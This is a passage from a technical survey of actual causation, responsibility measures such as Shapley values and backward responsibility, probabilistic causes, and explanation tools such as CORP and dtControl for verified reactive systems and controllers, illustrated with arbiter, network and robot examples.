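This method shows where a trace violates a specification, but not which input led the system to violate it. In the arbiter example, suppose the specification is □(r2 → g2), which requires that user 2 gets a grant whenever user 2 asks. If both users ask at step 0 and user 1 gets the grant, the trace violates the specification. Changing either r2 or g2 at step 0 would repair the trace, so the method counts both as causes. It does not count user 1's request, because the specification does not mention it. The method edits the trace without checking how the arbiter would have responded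 to different requests.

Baier and colleagues describe first steps towards applying the conditions to software that users configure by switching features on and off. A cause is then a minimal combination of feature settings with which the software always shows a bug, though some other configuration avoids it. Knowing the cause helps developers decide which features to inspect and users decide which to switch off until the bug is fixed.

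### Causes of runs that never end

Halpern and Pearl usually assume finitely many variables, but a run of an arbiter contains infinitely many events. *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) adapts their definition to such runs. The effect is a property of the run, such as "eventually e", and so is the cause. A property is the set of runs on which it holds. The cause may mention only inputs, because they are what the environment could have done differently.

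Whether an alternative run is relevant depends on how close it is to the actual run, which is usually measured by comparing their inputs. Run A is at least as close as run B if, wherever A's inputs differ from those of the actual run, B's inputs differ too. If A drops the request at step 3 and B drops the requests at steps 3 and 8, A is closer. If B drops only the request at step 8, neither is closer than the other.

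A property is the cause of an effect on the actual run if it meets three conditions, which correspond to AC1, AC2 and AC3:

- The actual run has both the cause and the effect.
- The closest runs without the cause lack the effect.
- No narrower property meets both of these conditions.

Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a run in which input x holds at every step and the effect is "eventually e". The cause is "eventually x". The reasons are easiest to see if one assumes that the system outputs e as soon as x arrives at any step, and that it also outputs e if a second input, y, arrives at step 0. The input y never arrives in the actual run.

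"Always x" is too narrow. In the closest runs without it, x is missing at only one step, so e still appears. "Y or eventually x" is too wide. The closest run without it has neither input and no e, so it passes the closest-runs test, but so does the narrower property "eventually x". "Eventually x" is also the sensible answer because y, like Billy's stone, could have produced the effect but did not in this run.

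Finkbeiner and colleagues found a shorter way to express all three conditions. Changing more of the actual run's inputs gives runs further from it. A run belongs to the cause if the effect occurs on it and on every run at least as close to the actual one. The cause is the largest set of runs with the effect that, for every run it contains, also contains all closer ones. In the example, e occurs on a run in which y arrives at step 0 and x never arrives. Removing y gives a closer run without e, so the first run is outside the cause.

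There can be only one largest set of this kind, so the cause is unique if it exists. It may not exist if the system is nondeterministic, because the same inputs might then lead to a run without the effect.

The reformulation also deals with a problem in the original conditions, which assume that some runs without the cause are closest to the actual run. Philosophers call this the limit assumption, and it can be false. Suppose that user 1 of the arbiter asks at every step, and the effect is that user 1 gets infinitely many grants, written □◇g1. The natural candidate for the cause is that user 1 asks infinitely often, written □◇r1. On any run without this cause, user 1 asks only finitely often. Adding one more request to such a run gives a run that is closer to the actual one but still has finitely many requests, so there is no closest run without the cause.

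The repaired condition requires that, for every run outside the cause, the effect fails on some run at least as close to the actual one. This definition does not refer to closest runs. In the example, each run with finitely many requests meets the requirement itself, since user 1 gets only finitely many grants on it. The condition therefore confirms □◇r1 as the cause.

The same effect in the same system can also have different causes in different runs. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) describes a system that permanently switches on an output once it has received two input signals less than three steps apart. If signals arrive only at steps 0 and 1, the cause is that they arrived at exactly those steps. Signals at steps 5 and 6 would have had the same effect, but none arrived then in this run. If signals arrive at every step, no particular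 pair is needed, and the cause is that two signals arrived less than three steps apart at some point.

### How hard temporal causes are to compute

Software can check proposed causes and find them. *Checking and Sketching Causes on Temporal Sequences*, by Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, presents CATS, the first tool that could verify whether a given temporal property is a cause. CATS can also search through candidates. An algorithm by Finkbeiner and colleagues constructs the cause directly, as an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the cause.

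The size of this automaton can grow roughly exponentially with the size of the system and doubly exponentially with the size of the effect. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ passes four billion at n = 5. Carelli and colleagues proved that the number of exponents cannot be reduced, because some effects require an automaton that large. They also slightly improved the bounds for several common kinds of effect. The bound grows only linearly with the length of the actual run.

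These are worst cases, and the effects engineers ask about are usually much smaller than the systems. The result still matters for perspicuity as well as computing time, because nobody could understand a cause with millions of states.

Carelli and colleagues also studied whether a cause is of the same kind as its effect. The answer is yes for three kinds:

- Safety properties, such as "user 2 never gets a grant", whose violation always shows after finitely many steps.
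- Guarantee properties, such as "eventually e", whose fulfilment shows after finitely many steps.
- Recurrence properties, such as "user 1 gets infinitely many grants".

If an effect is a persistence property, which requires something to hold from some step onwards, its cause need not be one too. The same is true of obligation properties, which combine safety and guarantee properties. In one counterexample, input a holds at every step. The effect is that a always holds, or that a returns at least once after an interruption. Its cause is that a holds infinitely often, which is not an obligation property.

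If the effect is a safety property, any run outside the cause can be identified after finitely many steps, so a computer can represent the cause by a list of forbidden beginnings. Tools can then use operations on automata for finite sequences, which take less computation.

### What guarantees an outcome, and what would have avoided it

An engineer who wants to repair the arbiter may care less about what caused the failure in one run than about what would produce the same failure again. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore define two other notions for reactive systems, both of which researchers already used for neural networks.

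A sufficient reason for an effect is a set of input events in the actual run such that every run of the system with those events also shows the effect. An event is the presence or absence of an input at a particular step. A sufficient reason is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

In the arbiter's run where both users ask at every step, user 2 never gets a grant. User 1's request at step 0 locks the arbiter in Closed, so that request alone is a minimal sufficient reason for this effect. It is the only one, because any set of events that omits this request allows a run in which user 2 asks alone at step 0 and gets the grant. The engineer who suspected user 1's repeated requests would see at once that the later ones made no difference.

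An effect always has a sufficient reason, because the complete list of inputs determines the run, but it may not have a minimal one. For example, if the effect is that user 1 gets infinitely many grants, any infinite set of user 1's requests is sufficient, and it remains sufficient after any one request is removed.

Temporal sufficient reasons solve this problem. They are properties of the inputs that hold on the actual run and guarantee the effect. The minimal sufficient reason is the most general such property. When the effect is infinitely many grants, this property is □◇r1. A most general property always exists and is simple to construct. Taking all runs of the system that show the effect and deleting their outputs leaves the set of all input sequences that lead to the effect.

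Frenkel and Rutman Moshe note that this set no longer depends on the actual run, except that the run must show the effect. For user 2's lack of grants, the minimal temporal sufficient reason is that user 2 never asks before user 1 has asked, which includes runs in which nobody asks at all. That is useful for a repair that should cover every case, but it would be a poor answer to user 2, who did ask and wants to know what went wrong this time.

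A contrastive explanation is a run of the system without the effect. It is minimal if no other such run is closer to the actual one, again judged by differences in inputs. For user 2, the minimal contrastive explanation is the run in which user 1 skips only the request at step 0, so that user 2 gets one grant. If the effect is instead that user 1 eventually gets a grant, each request by user 1 is on its own a minimal sufficient reason, so a contrastive explanation must remove all of them.

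The last example illustrates a general theorem that a minimal contrastive explanation must change at least one event in every minimal sufficient reason. In work on neural networks the two notions determine each other, but Frenkel and Rutman Moshe argue that this duality fails for reactive systems. In the case of infinitely many grants, for example, many runs avoid the effect, but there are no minimal sufficient reasons from which to derive contrastive explanations.

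Checking a proposed sufficient reason is PSPACE-complete, whether the reason is a set of events or a temporal property. This is as hard as model checking a formula of linear temporal logic. The memory needed grows at most polynomially with the problem's size, but the known algorithms may take exponential time. Checking a minimal contrastive explanation is also PSPACE-complete. According to the paper's introduction, so is checking a minimal sufficient reason, but the paper proves only that this is at least as hard and gives a doubly exponential upper bound.

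Finding explanations can take longer than checking them. The upper bound for finding a minimal set of events is triply exponential in the size of the effect, and for a minimal contrastive explanation it is doubly exponential. The bound for a minimal temporal sufficient reason is only exponential, because the construction does not have to compare runs for closeness.

The three notions answer different questions. The table applies them to the broken bottle and to the system with inputs x and y, using the temporal versions for the latter:

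| Question | Notion | The bottle shatters | "Eventually e" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is to blame? | actual cause | Suzy's throw | x arrives at some step |
| What guarantees the outcome? | minimal sufficient reason | Suzy's throw, or Billy's throw | x arrives at some step, or y at step 0 |
| What would have avoided it? | minimal contrastive explanation | neither child throws | neither x nor y ever arrives |

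"Blame" is too strong a word if it implies moral fault. User 1 caused user 2's lack of grants only by asking for a printer, and could not have known how the arbiter would respond.

None of the three takes into account what the person asking already knows. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation as a fact that the person does not know for certain but that, if true, would be an actual cause in every situation she considers possible. In their example, Mr Johansson worked in asbestos manufacturing and has lung cancer. Someone who knows his job but not the danger of asbestos needs to hear about the danger, and someone who knows the danger but not his job needs to hear about his job.

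By this account, telling an engineer that user 1 asked at step 0 may explain nothing, because she can already see the request in the trace. She doesn't know the arbiter's rule, so her explanation has to include part of the model. The account agrees with Bohlender and Köhl's view that an explanation is relative to a group, but it replaces their appeal to understanding with a list of the situations the person considers possible. A computer can work with such a list, but someone has to supply it.

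### Whoever chooses the model influences the answer

An obvious objection to all these definitions is that the answer depends on choices the modeller makes before the analysis starts. In the stone-throwing model with only the variables ST, BT and BS, for example, the two children play identical roles. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that this model cannot distinguish Suzy's stone arriving first from both stones arriving together, so it counts both throws as causes. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) likewise treats the model with SH and BH as the better one. But the modeller adds these variables because she already believes that Suzy's throw was the cause and wants the model to show why.

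The forest fire is a more troubling case. Lightning and the match both occurred, and either was enough to start the fire. Suppose we add a variable for "there was a match but no lightning", and say that the fire breaks out if there is lightning or if this variable is true. The fire still breaks out in exactly the same circumstances, yet under all three versions of the definition lightning is now the only cause, and the match is not even part of a cause. Halpern defends this result on the ground that adding the variable signals an interest in whether lightning was responsible, but the arsonist's lawyer would share that interest.

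Halpern and Pearl call the dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think it puts the dispute in the right place, because people can then argue about which model better represents the situation, as they do in court. This is a good reply if both sides can see the model and propose another, but it would have helped subpostmasters little, because they lacked the data to do so.

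A different repair adds information about what is normal. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that there must be more to causality than structural equations and combines them with a theory of defaults. This allows the analysis to disregard imagined scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened. For example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Under all three versions, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, although there would have been no poison without it. Halpern holds that considering normality gives a better verdict. However, the modeller then also has to decide what is normal and justify that choice.

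The objection is weaker in model checking, because engineers fix the states, inputs and outputs of a formal model when they verify the design, usually before anyone has an interest in blaming a particular party. They still have to choose a measure of closeness, and that choice can completely change the answer.

If closeness on the arbiter is measured by counting how many inputs differ, dropping user 1's request at step 0 and dropping it at step 7 give runs equally close to the actual one, since each changes one input. In the first run, user 2 gets a grant, so the effect fails. The repaired condition then excludes the second run from the cause as well, although dropping the request at step 7 makes no difference to user 2. The same reasoning excludes every run except the actual one, so the "cause" is that both users asked at every step, which merely repeats the trace. The usual measure, which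 is based on where inputs differ, correctly picks out the request at step 0.

The usual measure is defensible. It ranks one run as closer than another only if its changes are among the other's, which is hard to dispute, and it leaves all other pairs unranked. One can also write the measure as a temporal formula, so an auditor can read it and repeat the analysis with a different measure. Carelli and colleagues proved their results about kinds of causes for a wide range of measures, so those results do not depend on the choice of measure, although the cause of a particular effect may.

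A less visible choice is what can count as a cause. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, exogenous variables cannot be causes, and in temporal causality only inputs can be. The cause found in the arbiter example is therefore user 1's request, although most engineers would say that the fault lies in the biased rule. An investigator who analysed a Horizon shortfall this way would trace it to what the subpostmaster had typed, even if a bug had turned correct entries into a false balance. To find the bug, she would have to let the program's own steps vary, as coverage does with state labels, or compare the program with a version that behaves correctly.

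## Theories of how much each part contributed

Suppose 11 people vote in an election between two candidates. Under the older versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition, every vote for the winner is a cause of the victory, whether the result is 6–5 or 11–0. But switching one of those votes would have changed the result only in the 6–5 election.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility. A cause has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. In an 11-voter election won 6–5, k is 0, so each of the winner's voters has degree 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch sides before one more vote decides the result, so each voter has degree 1/6.

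Engineers can use the degree of responsibility to find redundancy. In the system that gives three grants where one is enough, each grant has degree 1/3. Chockler and Halpern treat many low degrees as a warning that the specification is incomplete or the system has superfluous states. But low degrees are desirable in a system that must tolerate faults.

Because the degree depends only on the smallest set of changes, it can miss large differences in how much components contribute. Suppose a message starts at router b, which sends it either straight to gateway a or to router c. Router c forwards it to a or drops it, and a delivers it or drops it. The specification is ◇delivered. To guarantee delivery, an engineer must ensure that a and either b or c behave well. With a and b, the message goes straight to a, which delivers it. With a and c, it reaches a by either route and is delivered. If only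 b and c are guaranteed to behave well, a may still drop the message. The smallest sufficient group containing any one of the three has two members, so a degree based on group size is 1/2 for each, even though a is indispensable and b and c can replace each other.

### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a finer measure in 1953 as a fair way to divide a profit that several people earned together. Researchers now also use it to score how much each input contributed to a machine-learning prediction.

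The calculation for the network assumes that the engineer gains control of a, b and c one at a time, in random order. In each order, one of them completes a sufficient group, and its share is the proportion of orders in which it does so. If a comes first, whichever of b and c comes next completes the group. If a comes second or third, a completes it. This happens in four of the six orders, so a's share is 4/6, or 2/3. b and c each complete the group in one order, so they get 1/6 each.

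In general, let g(C) be 1 if the group C is sufficient and 0 if it is not. With n players, the share of player i is

Sh(i) = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [g(C ∪ {i}) − g(C)],

where the sum runs over all groups C without i. For a, the groups {b}, {c} and {b, c} contribute 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. For b, only {a} contributes. The shares add up to 1 whenever all players together can secure the specification and it does not hold without them.

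Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to exactly the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, and a player's share in two combined games is the sum of their shares in each. The last condition, additivity, is natural for money, but it is less obvious why shares in a failure should obey it.

### From a formal model to a game

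*Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) derives g from a game played on a formal model. One player, Sat, tries to meet the specification and picks the next step in every state in the group C. The opponent, Unsat, tries to violate the specification and picks the next step in all other states. g(C) is 1 if Sat has a strategy that wins whatever Unsat does. A state's importance value is its Shapley value in this game. Unlike coverage, which changes the labels of states, this method leaves the model unchanged and varies only the choices the model already allows.

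The main example is a system that repeatedly tests a server. In the state "ok", the system may wait or start a new check. The server then answers correctly or fails. The specification requires infinitely many checks and only finitely many failures. Sat, the player trying to satisfy the specification, must control the choices of both "ok" and the server to guarantee this, so each has importance 1/2.

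With a backup server, a state "check" picks which server to test. Sat now needs "ok" and any two of "check" and the two servers. If only one server works, "check" can keep choosing it, and if both work, the choice does not matter. The importance of "ok" remains 1/2, while "check" and the two servers get 1/6 each. The backup makes the first server much less critical but does not help if the system stops testing.

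Computing importance values can take doubly exponential time if the specification is an arbitrary formula of linear temporal logic. Most of that time goes into solving the game. Sat's response to each move cannot depend on Unsat's later moves, so the standard method turns the formula into a deterministic automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. Trying all groups of states adds only a single exponential. Mascle and colleagues proved that the worst case is unavoidable even for deciding whether a state has any importance, and they consider practical applications "essentially impossible" for the full logic.

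For simpler specifications, such as "eventually p" or "infinitely often p", a computer can solve each game quickly, but 40 states can form more than a trillion groups. Deciding whether a state has any importance is NP-complete for these specifications, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Computing the exact value is at least as hard.

### Before and after an accident

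The importance value is forward-looking because it covers everything the system might do. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines forward responsibility similarly for people or programs that act in turn and may not know everything the others have done. A group is forward responsible for an outcome if it has a strategy that always prevents the outcome and no smaller part of the group has such a strategy. Backward responsibility concerns a single run in which the outcome occurred, and depends on who could have prevented it in that run.

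In one example, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun that is already loaded. To rule out the death, guard 3 must cooperate with guard 1 or guard 2, so the forward shares are 2/3 for guard 3 and 1/6 for each of the others. Suppose guard 1 then loads the gun, guard 2 does not fire it, and guard 3 fires the other gun. Guard 3 knew all this and could have prevented the death alone, so guard 3's backward share is 1.

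Baier and colleagues call this version strategic because it counts only what the players could have ensured given what they knew. Their causal version keeps the other players' strategies fixed, whether or not they were known. If guard 3 fired only because guard 1 had loaded a gun, guard 1 could also have prevented the death by not loading it, so each gets 1/2.

A designer deciding where to add a backup needs forward values, since she does not know which run will go wrong. An investigator needs backward values after an accident, because a part that is influential in general may have had no influence on the run that failed.

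Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, developed the backward analysis for formal models. They take a failing run and make every state on it repeat its actual choice, unless it belongs to the group under test. The optimistic version assumes that states off the run would have helped to meet the specification, and the pessimistic version assumes that they would have worked against it. For the network, these definitions give the following shares:

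| Case | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, before anything has happened | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| b sends the message to c, which drops it (optimistic) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b sends the message to c, which drops it (pessimistic) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| b sends the message to a, which drops it (either version) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When *c* drops the message, it never reaches *a*. The optimistic version assumes that *a* would have delivered it, so either *b* or *c* could have saved it. The pessimistic version gives *a* the largest share because *a* might have dropped the message too. This result is strange for an inquiry but makes sense for an engineer who wants to know which parts she would have had to secure against an attacker.

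The optimistic version is also easier to compute. Baier and colleagues show that computing it takes polynomial time for specifications that require the system to reach or avoid certain states, whereas in the pessimistic version even deciding whether a state has a positive share is NP-complete.

They also present an algorithm that starts with large blocks of states and keeps splitting only those that make a difference, until each of these is a single state. In a model with 999,002 states, it found the one responsible state in under two seconds, while listing all groups did not finish within a minute. The algorithm relies on most states being irrelevant. On two artificial models where 21 of 39 candidate states were responsible, it also ran out of time.

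### The slower stone-thrower

Billy's stone reaches the bottle after Suzy's has shattered it. His degree of responsibility is 0, because his throw is not an actual cause in the model that records whose stone hit. His causal backward responsibility is 1/2, because the children could have saved the bottle only by acting together, so the Shapley value divides the responsibility equally between them.

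*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* defends the equal division by replacing the children with two assassins who shoot at the same person, neither knowing about the other. Physics determines whose bullet arrives first, but we would hold both responsible. Baier and colleagues also object that Halpern's 2015 version singles out Suzy by holding fixed that Billy's stone does not hit, which is not anyone's decision. They want to compare only what the players could have done.

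The argument for giving Billy 0 is that his stone did not break anything. Someone who wants to know how the bottle broke, or which of two controllers shut down a pump, would be misled if the unused backup received half the credit. Criminal law often similarly distinguishes murder from attempted murder, even when both attackers behaved equally badly. The value 0 therefore suits reconstructing what happened, while 1/2 suits comparing what the two children did.

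Suzy's degree of responsibility is also uncertain. Chockler and Halpern set it at 1 if we may imagine Billy's accurate throw failing to hit an intact bottle. If we rule this out as unreasonable, her degree falls to 1/2, because we must then suppose that Billy does not throw.

### Causes in systems with chance

The but-for test is too strict for systems that involve chance, because a worn part can make a failure more likely without determining whether one occurs. The survey by Baier and colleagues describes the usual replacement, developed by philosophers, which requires a cause to come before its effect and raise the effect's probability. In symbols, Pr(E | C) > Pr(E), where Pr(E | C) is the probability of the effect E given that the cause C has occurred.

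Suppose a part degrades with probability 0.1, and that it fails with probability 0.5 if degraded and 0.05 if sound. The overall probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. Degradation comes before failure and raises the probability of failure from 0.095 to 0.5, so it is a cause of failure.

Without the condition on time, failure would also count as a cause of degradation. The probability that a failed part had degraded is 0.05 / 0.095, or about 0.53, well above the overall probability of degradation, 0.1. This happens with any numbers, because both inequalities are equivalent to Pr(C and E) > Pr(C) × Pr(E), which stays the same when C and E are swapped.

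An event can precede a failure and raise its probability without causing it. If a warning light comes on whenever the part degrades, the light also precedes failure and raises its probability to 0.5, but removing the bulb would prevent no failures. Knowing what raises the probability of a failure is enough to predict it, but preventing it requires knowing what an intervention would change.

A cause may also consist of several states, and the inequality can apply to each state (the strict version) or only to the whole set (the global version). Suppose a sensor gives the same reading for degraded parts, which make up a tenth of all parts, and for some sound parts, which make up another tenth. The probability of failure after this reading is (0.05 + 0.005) / 0.2 = 0.275. The set passes the test, although the sound parts in it do not. The global version suits a run-time monitor that cannot tell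 the states apart. The strict version is better for finding states that the system should avoid.

Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), in *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, extended both versions to systems in which a controller makes choices. They require a cause to raise the probability of the effect under every controller with which the cause can occur. Suppose the controller can react to degradation by reducing the load, which lowers the probability of failure to 0.02. The overall probability of failure is then 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.047, so degradation lowers the probability of failure under this controller. Degradation is no longer a cause in the model, even if the controller in actual use never reduces the load.

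This is useful at design time, because any cause that passes the test is dangerous whatever the controller does. To explain failures under a particular controller, an engineer should first hold that controller fixed. Degradation then becomes a cause again if the load stays high. Baier and colleagues also mention comparing controllers that take a certain action with those that do not. This comparison would point to the decision to keep the load high, because it raises a degraded part's probability of failure from 0.02 to 0.5.

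Causes that pass the test can still be poor predictors, so the 2022 paper uses two measures from statistics. Recall is the probability that the cause preceded a given failure, and precision is the probability that failure follows the cause. In the example without load control, recall is 0.53 and precision is 0.5, so watching for degradation would miss almost half of all failures. Finding a strict cause with the best possible recall takes polynomial time. For global causes, even the version of this problem without a controller's choices is NP-complete.

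Probabilities can also change gradually. Suppose the probability that a part is degraded rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the probability that a degraded part fails rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The overall probability of failure then rises from 0.095 to 0.16. The Aumann–Shapley value, an extension of the Shapley value to continuous quantities, divides this rise of 0.065 by raising both probabilities together in small steps. It attributes 0.05 to more frequent degradation and 0.015 to the higher failure probability of degraded parts. Raising the frequency of degradation first and the failure probability afterwards gives 0.045 and 0.02 instead. Baier and colleagues note in their survey that different paths from the old values to the new ones give different attributions, and that which path makes sense depends on the application.

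### Blame and liability

A share measures a part's power to avoid an outcome, whether or not the part had a duty to use it, so a court that divided damages by these shares could be unfair. Suppose that in the network b sends the message to c and c drops it. Router b did nothing wrong, since it was allowed to use either route, but the optimistic version gives b and c 1/2 each because either could have saved the message.

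The shares also depend on what the modeller treats as one player. If one company makes both routers and the modeller combines them, their joint forward share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, equal to the gateway's. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) assigns values to whole components, which correspond to companies better than states do, but a supplier could still change its share by arguing about where one component ends and the next begins.

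Some researchers instead use the Banzhaf index, which gives equal weight to every group that a player completes. Scaled to add up to 1, it gives a, b and c forward shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The ranking is the same but the shares differ, so a court dividing damages would need a reason to prefer one formula. Baier and colleagues warn against comparing their responsibility values across runs or models, and they avoid the word "blameworthiness" because their account leaves out intent and values.

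Blame usually depends on what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold it, each has blame 1/10.

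A degree of blame still does not settle liability, because it depends on what the person is assumed to have known, which a court has to decide. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure, her degree of blame for a patient's death is 0. A lawyer may reply that she should have known, and with that knowledge her degree of blame would be high. Chockler and Halpern also acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally.

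*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the structural-equations definition of causation with legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. In the 11–0 election, every vote counts as a cause because it is necessary to some set of six votes that suffices for victory. The test identifies causes but does not measure each one's share of responsibility.

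Knowing that a factor makes failure more likely is weaker evidence about the cause of a single accident. Sound parts fail too, so a worn part may have failed for a reason unrelated to its wear.

A positive backward share can support one element of a case against someone, that they could have helped to prevent the outcome. Duty, knowledge and intent need other evidence. A share of zero can be more useful if it stays at zero under reasonable changes to the model. For example, when b sends the message to a and a drops it, b and c get 0 under both the optimistic and the pessimistic version, which gives their maker a good defence.

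## Benchmark tests of explanation tools

Many algorithms for computing causes and responsibility shares take exponential time or worse on the hardest inputs, but an engineer may never encounter those inputs. Researchers run tools on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of models, to see how the tools perform on more ordinary inputs. They record the running time, which shows whether an engineer would get an answer at all, and the size of the output, which they usually take as a sign of whether she could read it.

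### Finding causes

CORP is a prototype implementation of the algorithm that constructs temporal causes as automata. In *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024) tested it on arbiters with up to four clients, all of which send requests at every step. In the hardest of these tests, the arbiter gives only grants that a client has requested, and the effect is that client 0 gets infinitely many grants. The cause is that client 0 makes requests infinitely often (□◇r0), as with the biased arbiter.

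| Clients | States of the arbiter | Time, older closeness measure | Time, simple measure | States of the cause automaton, simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.11 s | 0.11 s | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 2.04 s | 0.16 s | 24 |
| 4 | 46 | over 60 s (stopped) | 33.22 s | 214 |

The simple measure is the usual comparison of inputs. The older measure adds conditions to guarantee that closest runs exist, but the repaired definition of a cause no longer needs them. Dropping these conditions saved a lot of time, but adding a fourth client still multiplied the running time by about 200, and a fifth would probably exceed the time limit. The running time also depends heavily on the effect. When the effect was only that client 0 eventually gets a grant, CORP took 0.11 seconds even with four clients, and its automaton had two states.

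All the automata in the table describe the same short formula, but CORP does not print it. Finkbeiner and colleagues guessed it by hand. An engineer given the 214 states without the formula would have little chance of seeing that they mean "client 0 asks infinitely often".

CORP gave a more readable answer for some faulty circuits that a neural network had designed from specifications. In one case, the specification required output o4 to come on infinitely often if and only if input i2 stays on until input i0 comes on. The model checker returned an infinite run that violates this, and CORP traced the violation to four input values: i0 off at the first step, i0 and i2 off at the second, and i0 on at the third. Changing any one of these values gives a run that meets the specification, so an engineer would know which three steps to examine. Across all the faulty circuits, the cause automata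 had between 2 and 60 states.

The older tool CATS fills gaps in a formula that the user has sketched. It is guaranteed to find an existing cause only if the effect contains no temporal operator except "next". To compare the tools on such effects, Finkbeiner and colleagues generated random systems with 10 to 1,000 states and kept the runs two steps long, because CATS timed out on slightly larger problems. CORP also handled runs of ten steps, and the number of states hardly affected its running time.

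On six problems from CATS's own benchmarks, where the task was to check a proposed cause, CATS took between 0.72 and 22.84 seconds, while CORP took 0.11 seconds on each. CORP's identical times suggest that it spent most of each run starting up, so these problems are too easy to show its limits. The arbiter with 46 states is a better test of its limits, but it is tiny compared with the controllers that engineers want to understand.

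### From a table to a decision tree

A program can compute a controller from a formal model and a specification, usually as a table that lists the permitted actions for every state. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cruise control that must never let its car hit the one in front. A state consists of the speeds of both cars and the distance between them, and the actions are to decelerate, stay in neutral or accelerate. The table has 300,000 lines and takes up 418 megabytes.

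A decision tree can replace the table. Each inner node contains a test, such as "distance ≤ 10", and each leaf contains one or more actions. To find out what the controller does in a state, one starts at the top and follows the answers down to a leaf. The tool dtControl builds the tree by splitting the table recursively:

1. If all states in the table permit the same actions, make a leaf with these actions and stop.
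2. Otherwise, choose a test and make it a node.
3. Divide the table into the states that pass the test and those that fail it, and apply the procedure to each part.

A good test splits the states into groups that mostly share the same action. The tool usually measures disagreement within a group by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the proportion of states with a particular action. Suppose the action is "brake" in four states and "coast" in another four. A test that puts three "brake" states and one "coast" state on one side, and the reverse on the other, leaves an entropy of 0.81 on each side. A test that puts two of each on both sides leaves an entropy of 1, so the tool chooses the first test. The method looks only one step ahead and may produce a larger tree than necessary, but finding the smallest tree is NP-complete.

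A dtControl tree reproduces the controller's whole table, or at least gives a permitted action for every state, so a proof that the table is safe also applies to the tree. Decision trees in machine learning, by contrast, generalise from examples and get some cases wrong.

The first version of dtControl (2020) reduced the cruise control to 987 nodes, still too many to read. Keeping only one permitted action per state reduced this to three, but the car then slows to its minimum speed, which is safe, instead of keeping up with the one in front. dtControl 2.0 lets experts suggest their own tests. With tests derived from the equations of motion, 11 nodes were enough to represent every permitted action, and the result was clear enough for Ashok and colleagues to find a bug in the original model. This is one anecdote from the tool's developers, but it meets the criterion that Bohlender and Köhl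 considered, that an engineer can find a bug after reading the explanation.

Version 2.0 also handles states with several permitted actions better. The older method could treat a state that permits a, b and c as simply different from one that permits a, b and d, whereas the new one takes into account that a leaf with a and b would suit both. In tests of this method, a traffic controller with 16.6 million states shrank to a tree of 97 nodes, compared with 127 in the first version. A controller for a truck with a trailer has only 1.4 million states, but its tree had 31,499 nodes. The size of a tree evidently depends more on how regular the controller is than on the length of its table.

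Trees also repeat a series of tests whenever two branches need it. Binary decision diagrams, an older format, merge identical parts, but they usually test single bits of an encoded state, which are hard for a reader to interpret. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) combines the two formats. Its method takes the tests from a finished tree, arranges them in one fixed order, and merges identical parts. This can create impossible paths, such as one where the temperature is at most 19 but not at most 20, so the method removes them.

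On standard benchmarks, binary decision diagrams are generally larger than decision trees, but the new diagrams reduced the difference in size by 88% on average and were no larger than the trees in half of the cases. The trees were smaller in the remaining cases, probably because a tree can order its tests differently in each branch.

### Giving up some success for a smaller tree

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that produces a smaller tree if the user accepts a slightly lower probability of success. The permitted loss is called ε. The paper uses the example of a robot on a hillside that has to reach a place that needs repair without hitting obstacles. The robot can move in four directions, but each move has a 10% chance of making it slide south instead.

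The tree that dtControl 2.0 builds for the best controller has 33 nodes, of which 16 are tests. Some of these tests check for positions on the western edge of the grid, which the robot never enters under this controller. Leaving out such irrelevant choices reduces the tree to 21 nodes without lowering the probability of success. If the user accepts a loss of up to 0.001 in that probability, five nodes remain, and they can be summarised in one sentence: go up to the top border, then right to the edge, then down.

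The five-node tree leaves out the special instructions for positions where a better choice would rarely change the outcome. It sends the robot up in places where moving right would be safer, and the robot may then slide south several times and hit an obstacle. Such accidents are rare. For example, the probability of three slides in a row is 0.1³, or 0.001. At worst, about one more run in a thousand fails, which may be acceptable if the obstacles are rocks but not if they are people.

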